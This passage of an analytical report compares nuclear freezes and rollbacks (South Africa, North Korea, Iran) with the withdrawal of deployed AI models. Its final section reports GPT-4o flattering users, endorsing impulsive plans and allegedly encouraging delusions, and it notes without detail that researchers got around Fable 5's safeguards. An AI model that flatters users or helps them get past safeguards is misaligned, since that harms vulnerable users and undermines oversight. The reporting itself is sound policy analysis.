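Pakistan proposed that countries reduce the material they have set aside for future weapons, by amounts that narrow the gaps between their stocks. The proposal would not cover material in warheads. Inspectors would monitor material from retired warheads, along with civilian and naval stocks, to prevent its use in weapons.

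India and most other nuclear-armed countries want to ban new production and leave existing stocks alone, according to the EastWest Institute's *Pakistan's Stance on Fissile Material*. Supporters say a ban on production alone would be easier to negotiate, stop arsenals from growing without limit, and bring inspectors into plants in India, Pakistan and Israel. They would leave reductions to later agreements. Many countries without nuclear weapons worry that those agreements would never come. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, these countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament that they have had little power to enforce.

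Pakistan's complaint about the largest stocks is fair, but Pakistan does not need to match Russia and is not far behind India in finished weapons. Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear weapons spending rose 18% in 2025, faster than India* cites estimates of about 190 Indian warheads and 170 Pakistani ones.

Pakistan's case is stronger if one counts India's roughly 10 tons of plutonium from power reactors. The IPFM does not consider this directly available for weapons, because India uses it as reactor fuel. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, and by that measure 10 tons would be enough for 1,250. Pakistan therefore wants a treaty to cover reactor plutonium too. It also objects to the exemptions that let India buy nuclear fuel abroad, which could free India's own uranium for weapons.

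Delay also helps Pakistan, because it can keep producing while the talks are blocked. In an interview with Arms Control Today, Pakistan's representative said the country could not stop until it had closed the gap with India.

### Cap, then reduce, then eliminate

The U.S. goal in South Asia in the 1990s was "first to cap, then reduce, and finally eliminate" weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, according to the U.S. government's *Progress Toward Regional Nonproliferation in South Asia* (1994). India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and American officials believed that both India and Pakistan could assemble a few weapons fairly quickly.

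President Clinton proposed a worldwide production ban in September 1993. His administration argued that India and Pakistan could not call it discriminatory, because every country would have the same obligations. Both governments said they supported the idea. But a country with a large stock gives up much less by ending production, and this became Pakistan's main objection.

The United States also made Pakistan a more direct offer, but no deal resulted. Pakistan had paid for 38 F-16 fighters, but an American law had blocked their delivery since 1990 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. In April 1994 Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott proposed to release the planes in return for a verifiable cap, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Christian Science Monitor's *US Tries to Slow Down S. Asian Nuclear Programs* reports that Senator Larry Pressler, who had written the law,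 called this "a strange way to proceed with arms control" and threatened to block it in the Senate.

India was even harder to persuade, because it was also worried about China. China, Russia and Pakistan had accepted an American proposal for talks among five countries, but India had turned it down. Many Indians also saw nuclear weapons as a way to gain equal standing with the established powers.

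India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States then asked them to join the nuclear test ban, stop producing fissile material and open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024). In 2000 India repeated its promise not to test again and agreed to work towards a production ban, but both countries still produce material for weapons.

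The policy never got past its first step. The promise of later elimination may have made a cap less attractive, because a government that wanted to keep its weapons could see the cap as the start of losing them. The policy also offered India no matching cuts by China.

### Checking plants and checking the past

To verify a production ban, inspectors would have to confirm that known plants had closed or were making material only for permitted uses. A closed plant is easy to check. When IAEA inspectors visited South Africa's pilot enrichment plant in the early 1990s, they could see that workers had removed the equipment that made HEU. After that, they only had to return occasionally to check that nobody had put it back.

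Working plants are harder to inspect, because inspectors have to measure the output and track where it goes. India, for example, makes HEU for naval reactors, and even Pakistan's proposal would allow such production under inspection. Inspectors would also need to look for secret plants. When the United States turned against verification, it argued that effective inspections would be too expensive and could expose countries' security secrets, according to the Acronym Institute.

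A treaty that covered existing stocks would be harder to verify than a ban on new production because it would need a complete baseline declaration. Inspectors would have to estimate everything a country had ever produced, subtract what it had used in tests, sold or lost as waste, and compare the result with what it still had. For the United States, this would mean going back to the 1940s. Only the United States and Britain have published official figures for their weapons material, and estimates for other countries are often very uncertain, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*.

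A small error in a large stock can hide a lot of bombs. At 8 kilograms each, the plutonium estimates give:

| Stock | Bombs hidden by a 1 percent error | Bombs hidden by a 5 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 88 tons | 110 | 550 |
| United States, 38.4 tons | 48 | 240 |
| United Kingdom, 3.2 tons | 4 | 20 |
| A country with half a ton | 0 | 3 |

The real errors could be larger, because they depend on everything a country has produced, not just on what is left. Inspectors would also have trouble telling a country that had hidden 880 kilograms from one that had kept poor records. Hidden bombs, like hidden missiles, would matter more the further other countries had cut their arsenals.

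### What South Africa gave up

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had finished six simple bombs and made the HEU core of a seventh when its government decided in November 1989 to end the programme. The threat from Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola had faded, and the bombs had become a liability because the government wanted to end the country's isolation.

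Workers secretly dismantled South Africa's bombs, melted down the HEU and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT that July. In October it declared its HEU to the IAEA without mentioning that the material had come from weapons. The treaty did not require it to disclose that.

IAEA inspectors then had to work out whether the declaration was complete. They started by checking whether the uranium-235 that had gone into the pilot enrichment plant matched what had come out:

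uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in enriched uranium + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

Depleted uranium is the uranium left after a plant removes some of the uranium-235. Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium together held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium (HEU) did. Nobody had measured their contents accurately, because depleted uranium was worth so little.

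A hypothetical example shows why this mattered. Suppose the feed contained 3,000 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 1,900 ended up in the cylinders, 100 were lost and 1,000 went into HEU. If the true amount in the cylinders was 5 percent lower, the plant could have put another 95 kilograms into HEU. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the error could hide enough for almost four bombs.

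South Africa's nuclear material accounts did not balance at first. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" at both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made reactor fuel, and suggested poor measurement as a possible cause. It found no evidence that anything was missing from South Africa's declaration.

The inspectors also estimated how much HEU the pilot plant could have produced. They drew on its electricity records from 1980 onwards, registers of the material going in and out, and logs of when each part was running. They looked most closely at periods when output changed, such as the two years when the plant produced no HEU after a chemical accident in August 1979. They used technical reports to help estimate how much uranium the plant lost through chemical reactions. IAEA rules require countries to keep records for only five years, but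 many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's bombs and invited the IAEA to inspect the former weapons programme. By September the inspectors had examined many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) called it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared highly enriched uranium (HEU) matched what the plant could have made, given the normal uncertainties. The inspectors had also traced the HEU sent to the bomb makers and found that all of it had come back.

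The inspectors were confident, but they never claimed to have accounted for every kilogram. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the IAEA first concluded in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. The IAEA draws this conclusion only for countries that have accepted its stronger inspection rules, which South Africa did in 2002, so the delay makes the doubts look larger than they were. Kelley, the team's weapons engineer, says the fate of the bombs and their material was clear within six months.

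### Why cooperation mattered

South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see, including some outside the weapons programme. The only agreed limits concerned its foreign suppliers and the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley needed only about 30 working days in the field to investigate the weapons, while colleagues spent hundreds of days on the uranium.

But inspectors needed information as well as access. In 1992 they visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor. Their hosts said the air force used it as a store and workshop. South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for nuclear tests it never carried out, and Stumpf says it built a metal shed over one of them in 1987. The inspectors had probably stood over a test shaft without knowing it. After de Klerk's announcement, South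 Africa filled both shafts with sand and concrete while inspectors watched.

South Africa also made the work harder by destroying most of its secret weapons documents just before the announcement. The inspectors had to compare serial numbers on the remaining parts with surviving construction logs. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is to keep such evidence until someone has analysed it. But the documents that prove a country has dismantled its bombs can also show others how to build them. The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings, and later the archive records.

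South Africa had made HEU at one plant for about a decade and wanted inspectors to believe its account. Russia and the United States ran many plants for much longer. Even if inspectors could estimate their production with the same percentage error, that error would amount to enough material for far more bombs. A less cooperative government could also withhold the operating records that made the South African estimate possible.

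### Reducing stocks without counting everything

Countries can destroy surplus material without first proving how much they have. Under an agreement with the United States, Russia converted about 500 tons of HEU from weapons, enough for roughly 20,000 bombs, into fuel for power reactors. The United States converted or eliminated about 163 tons of its own. Monitors could measure the material each country gave up without knowing exactly how much it had kept.

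The next step, disposal, was harder. Russia and the United States agreed in 2010 to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium each. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025, five months after the United States ended its disposal programme. Secrecy was another obstacle to international checks. Between 1996 and 2002, the two countries and the IAEA developed devices that could check weapons material without revealing its secret properties to inspectors, but never put them into use.

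Podvig suggests that a production ban could also provide for eliminating existing material under inspection. Inspectors would already have to track new civilian material in the nuclear-armed countries, so they could use the same methods for any surplus those countries gave up. Reductions could then begin without a complete account of past production. But the arrangement would not satisfy Pakistan, because each country would still decide how much to keep.

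## North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015: a freeze and a rollback

South Africa dismantled its bombs because its government no longer wanted them. North Korea and Iran wanted to keep their nuclear programmes, so other countries had to offer them something in return for accepting limits. Under the Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed in October 1994, North Korea froze the plants it could use to make plutonium for bombs. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran gave up most of its enrichment equipment and almost all its enriched uranium. The North Korean freeze lasted eight years. The United States left the JCPOA less than three years after it was agreed, although Iran was keeping to the limits.

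### What North Korea froze

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs. North Korea refused to open two waste sites that could have settled the matter, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT. The Agreed Framework ended the crisis that followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

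KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal, lists four main plants under the freeze:

| Plant | State in 1994 | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Working | Make about 6 kg of plutonium a year |
| Reprocessing plant, Yongbyon | Partly finished | Separate plutonium from used fuel |
| 50-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Under construction | With the reactor at Taechon, make about 275 kg a year |
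| 200-megawatt reactor, Taechon | Under construction | See above |

North Korea had also just unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods from the small reactor. They contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least three bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms each. American technicians helped seal the rods in steel canisters, but the canisters stayed in a pool at Yongbyon, close to the reprocessing plant.

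In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, which would be less useful for making bombs, by a target date of 2003. It would also arrange 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994) reproduces the terms, which also included steps towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

The deal left the hardest steps until last. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that North Korea would freeze its plants first, later let the IAEA account for all its nuclear material, and only then dismantle the plants. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen sites but could not search the rest of the country for other sites.

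The freeze kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in the rods and from making perhaps another 48 kilograms in the small reactor over eight years. Halting the two unfinished reactors mattered more, because they could have made almost 1,400 kilograms, enough for about 170 bombs, if both had run for five of those years. This is an upper limit, since North Korea might never have finished them even without the freeze. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed either one, even after the freeze ended.

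### A restart in two months

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium. They said the North Koreans admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November, and the small reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon were soon back in use:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart its plants |
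| 31 December 2002 | The last IAEA inspectors leave |
| February 2003 | The small reactor is running again |
| June 2003 | North Korea finishes separating the plutonium from the rods, by its own later account |
| October 2006 | First nuclear test |

North Korea could move this fast because it still had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant, trained staff and a supply of used fuel. The fuel mattered most. If the fuel rods had left the country in 1995, North Korea would have had to run the small reactor for four or five years to replace their plutonium. Removing a few truckloads of fuel would have added more delay than the rest of the freeze. But North Korea had agreed to give up the fuel only as the new reactors neared completion, and until then it could use the rods to punish the United States for breaking its promises.

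### Who broke the Agreed Framework?

North Korea broke the Agreed Framework first, if its enrichment programme was as serious as American officials believed. The Framework's list of frozen plants covered only the plutonium route to a bomb, much as SALT I covered only launchers. But in the Framework North Korea also promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both gave up enrichment plants. It bought centrifuges and designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan while it was receiving fuel oil under the deal. Critics of the deal concluded that North Korea had never meant to disarm, and that the United States had paid it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium.

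Defenders point out that the United States was also breaking its promises. The oil often arrived late, Washington kept most of its sanctions until 2000, and workers only began pouring concrete for the first new reactor in August 2002, months before both reactors were due to be finished. The Framework was an executive agreement, not a treaty, so it depended on Congress for money each year. On this view, North Korea started enriching uranium in case the United States did not deliver.

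The two accounts are compatible, and neither explains why the United States responded to enrichment by ending the oil shipments. North Korea's plutonium was ready to use, while its enrichment plant was years away. In 2002, American intelligence thought the plant might produce enough uranium for two bombs a year by the middle of the decade, but the first enrichment hall North Korea showed to outsiders was new in 2010. By then North Korea had tested two bombs. The Bush administration had good reason to think North Korea was cheating, but it gave up a verified limit on plutonium without having any way to stop enrichment.

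### What Iran gave up

Iran's rollback began with a freeze. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and stopped adding centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235, while it negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, it received limited relief from sanctions that had roughly halved its oil exports. The freeze kept Iran from improving its position during the talks. One of the main objections to Reagan's plan to negotiate reductions before a freeze had been that it would allow such improvements.

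Before the other countries lifted their main sanctions in January 2016, Iran had to make the cuts listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation:

| | Cut | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | More than 13,000, about two-thirds | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Enriched uranium | About 98 percent | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent |
| Arak reactor | Core removed and filled with concrete | New design; used fuel leaves the country |
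| Underground plant at Fordow | All enrichment stopped | No enrichment for 15 years |

The Arak reactor was still under construction, but once finished it could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran filled the reactor's core with concrete, which made it unusable, but it put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal and could in principle reinstall them.

Cutting the uranium stock mattered as much as cutting the number of centrifuges, because most of the work of making bomb fuel comes early. This is how much uranium contains one bomb's worth of uranium-235, 25 kilograms by the IAEA's measure, at each level of enrichment:

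| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | about 3,500 kg |
| 3.67 percent | 681 kg |
| 20 percent | 125 kg |
| 60 percent | 42 kg |
| 90 percent (weapons-grade) | 28 kg |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent removes about four-fifths of the unwanted uranium-238. A country with a large stock at that level has therefore done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb without exceeding the level a power reactor needs. The JCPOA limited the stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount needed for a bomb.

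Negotiators measured the combined effect as breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time was two to three months before the talks and about 12 months under the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). These figures exclude the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. As with the response window in an AI pause, a long breakout time helps only if others detect the breach early and are willing to act.

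### Watching every step from the mine

The JCPOA's inspectors counted machines at Iran's known plants. They also monitored its uranium mines and mills, and the workshops that made, assembled and stored centrifuges (NTI, 2018). To build a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory. Inspectors in North Korea did no comparable monitoring, which is one reason its enrichment programme could stay hidden for years.

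If inspectors suspected activity somewhere else, Iran could delay their visit by no more than 24 days. Critics said this was long enough to clear out a small workshop. That worry is reasonable for work on bomb parts, which may leave little trace, but less so for enrichment, because uranium particles are very hard to remove from a building. The extra monitoring was cheap. The IAEA (2025) put its cost at €10.4 million a year, with less than half coming from voluntary contributions.

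The limits on centrifuge numbers were set to start lifting after 10 years, and the limit on enrichment levels after 15. Monitoring would have lasted 20 years at centrifuge workshops and 25 years at mines.

### What Iran still knew

Iran had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges by 2014, most of them an old and unreliable type called the IR-1. Its engineers knew how to build, connect and run them, and inspectors could not remove that knowledge. The JCPOA dealt with this only by slowing further learning. It limited how many advanced centrifuges Iran could test and barred it from using them to accumulate enriched uranium.

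After the United States withdrew from the deal, Iran tested many new centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association (2022) concluded that Iran could easily put the centrifuges back in storage but that what it had learned about them was "not reversible". It expected this knowledge to affect the 12-month breakout time only slightly if the deal resumed, because inspectors would notice immediately if Iran reinstalled the centrifuges. Knowledge shortens a breakout, but a country still has to build the equipment and produce the material, and inspectors can watch for both.

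The effect is probably larger in AI. A company that deletes a model keeps the staff and methods that produced it, and could train a similar model on the same chips without rebuilding anything like a centrifuge hall.

### Enrichment after the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored all American sanctions by November. The IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was within the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, while European governments tried and largely failed to keep trade going. It then exceeded the limits one at a time:

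| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg of enriched uranium and the 3.67 percent limit |
| November 2019 | Restarted enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent |

By December 2020 the breakout time had fallen to three or four months. In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the JCPOA limit, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further.

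North Korea had plutonium for several bombs about six months after announcing its restart. Iran took 17 months just to bring its breakout time down to three or four months. This comparison overstates the rollback's advantage, because Iran was not hurrying. It announced most of its steps in advance and hoped to trade them for sanctions relief. At full speed, Iran would have needed about a year to make material for one bomb, still twice as long as North Korea took to make material for three.

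That extra time gave other governments several chances to repair the deal. They negotiated in 2021 and 2022 but did not reach an agreement.

### Would the Iran deal have failed anyway?

Critics of the 2015 Iran deal thought its limits were too weak or expired too soon. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, their main objection was that Iran could keep enriching uranium and move closer to a bomb while technically complying. The Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment in the later years of the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) used the plan to estimate that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, even if Iran obeyed every rule.

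This is a serious weakness. The 12-month breakout time was never permanent, a government could wait for the limits to end, and the critics were right that the deal needed a successor. But by the end of the deal's fifth year, the American withdrawal had already brought breakout time down to the level they feared, about eight years early. If the JCPOA had survived, Iran would still have been limited to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in 2025, and inspectors would have known where it was.

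Deeper cuts would probably not have saved the Iran deal. Trump's objections included Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, which the deal did not cover. The North Korean freeze also ended over activity outside the plants it listed. The depth of the limits determined how fast each country could recover its capabilities and how much warning others had, but whether the agreements survived depended on politics.

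### Paying for restraint

The two deals rewarded restraint differently. North Korea received oil in instalments and would get the reactors, its largest reward, only as it gave up its largest assets. Each side could therefore punish the other by halting its part of the deal, which may have helped keep the freeze in place for eight years. But this arrangement also gave North Korea a reason to keep its plants ready to restart.

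Iran had to make its cuts before it received most of its reward. Trump could then take back the reward with a signature, while Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up. A country that agrees to a deep rollback takes this risk, so it has good reason to demand rewards that are hard to withdraw. A freeze carries less of this risk because the country can switch its plants back on.

Critics of both deals also objected to rewarding countries that had broken nuclear rules, since others might start programmes to trade them for concessions. The worry is fair, but pressure alone had a poor record. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to nearly 20,000 while sanctions tightened.

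### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. The strikes probably rolled back Iran's equipment further than the JCPOA did.

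But the bombing also ended the inspections that could have shown what was left. Inspectors normally check uranium this close to weapons-grade every month, and they have not seen Iran's stock since the strikes. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack. Inspectors were due there the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

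Inspections partly resumed after Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran then let inspectors into almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding full information.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, which led to a wider war. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) gives the memorandum's nuclear terms. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all its sanctions. The two governments would settle the future of enrichment within 60 days. Fighting resumed within two weeks of the signing,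 and the deadline passed on 17 August without a deal.

In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss wider inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors' findings help an enemy choose targets. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the IAEA as saying that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

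Western governments reply in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety problem now keeps inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations. Iran has reason to fear sharing the location of its uranium, but that fear does not fully explain its conduct. It stopped the extra inspections in 2021, four years before the bombing, and ended the Cairo agreement because of a resolution.

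Any new rollback would have to start by finding the uranium. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials who worked on the earlier talks expect this to be long and difficult. In 2015 Iran shipped most of its stock to Russia. Diluting the uranium instead would leave it in Iran, where working centrifuges could enrich it again.

Both governments now want a deal that will not end the way the last one did. Iran wants guarantees against further war, but Trump calls its terms unacceptable (Reuters, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). Trump wants an agreement that no later president can reverse (Daily Pakistan, *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran*, 2026). On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if the United States was serious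 (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

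## Withdrawing AI models that are already in use

To undo its rollback, Iran had to reinstall thousands of centrifuges and enrich tons of uranium. An AI company that withdraws a model can often bring it back within a day, because it has only switched off a service and still has the weights. Withdrawal takes several forms, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Form | Example | What it reduced | What the developer kept |
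|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | New filter on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Answers to some cybersecurity requests | The whole model, still in service |
| Restricted access | Claude Mythos, from April 2026 | The number of users | The model and its own use of it |
| End of public service | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Use by the public in the app | The weights, and sales to software developers |
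| Removal from particular users | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | One customer's use | The model and other customers |
| Deletion | Everalbum's face recognition models, 2021 | The models themselves | Staff, methods and other data |

Removing a model from one customer affects fewer people than ending a public service, but it is more disruptive for that customer, who may have built other systems around the model.

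### Changing a model that stays in service

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The results of its usual tests had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

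This rollback was about as easy as one can be, because the harm was obvious within days, a better version was ready, and hardly anyone had come to rely on the one being withdrawn.

A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

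The filter removed nothing from the model. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but it has different safeguards.

### Limiting who may use a model

Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 only to selected companies and agencies, because it was unusually good at hacking. These organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations by June. Since the public had never had Mythos, the restriction was closer to a cap on access than a rollback.

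On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

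According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

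The government acted because of the Amazon report. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the order prevented almost no harm from this technique. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government's better argument is that someone who can bypass the safeguards for a minor task might learn to bypass them for a serious one, and only those safeguards kept Fable's public users from using the abilities of Mythos.

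Washington next intervened in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI started with 20 partners, whom the government approved "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

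| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control order, 12 June 2026 | Request, reported 25 June 2026 |
| Legal basis | Export control law and regulations | None; OpenAI agreed |
| Effect | Both models off for all users | Release limited to approved partners |
| Outcome | Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | Wider testing, then public launch set for 9 July |

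Companies do not legally need permission to release a model, and an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, as a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called OpenAI's Sam Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. Such a request was hard to refuse two weeks after the order against Anthropic. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who describes the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

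Neither intervention limited what the companies could do with their models internally. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development.

A company can also hold back what its models have discovered. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect data, and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the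 weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Reportedly, this too was a request, not a legal order. The companies kept the findings and the models that produced them. That same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If other models can find the same weaknesses, secrecy mainly gives people time to replace the vulnerable codes.

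### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's writing, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The company tried again in January 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Users campaigned against the decision again, but OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o in their own software, so the model was not fully withdrawn.

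The users who objected most to losing GPT-4o were often those it may have harmed most. Lawsuits against OpenAI alleged that the model had encouraged delusions and suicide in users who confided in it. Many other users lost something they valued that had posed little danger to them. OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw the model succeeded largely because most users had already moved to newer ones.

Companies seldom delete the models they retire. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep past models available for research and possible later use, and it cited the models' possible interests. The promise makes sense for those purposes, but it means Anthropic will be able to reverse any of its retirements.

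### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US military's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of a large organisation giving up a frontier model. It happened because Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. The removal had nothing to do with Claude being too dangerous to use.

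| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump orders most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gives the Pentagon six months |
| 3 March | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its removal within 180 days |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel declaration and the government-wide ban |
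| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2–1 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

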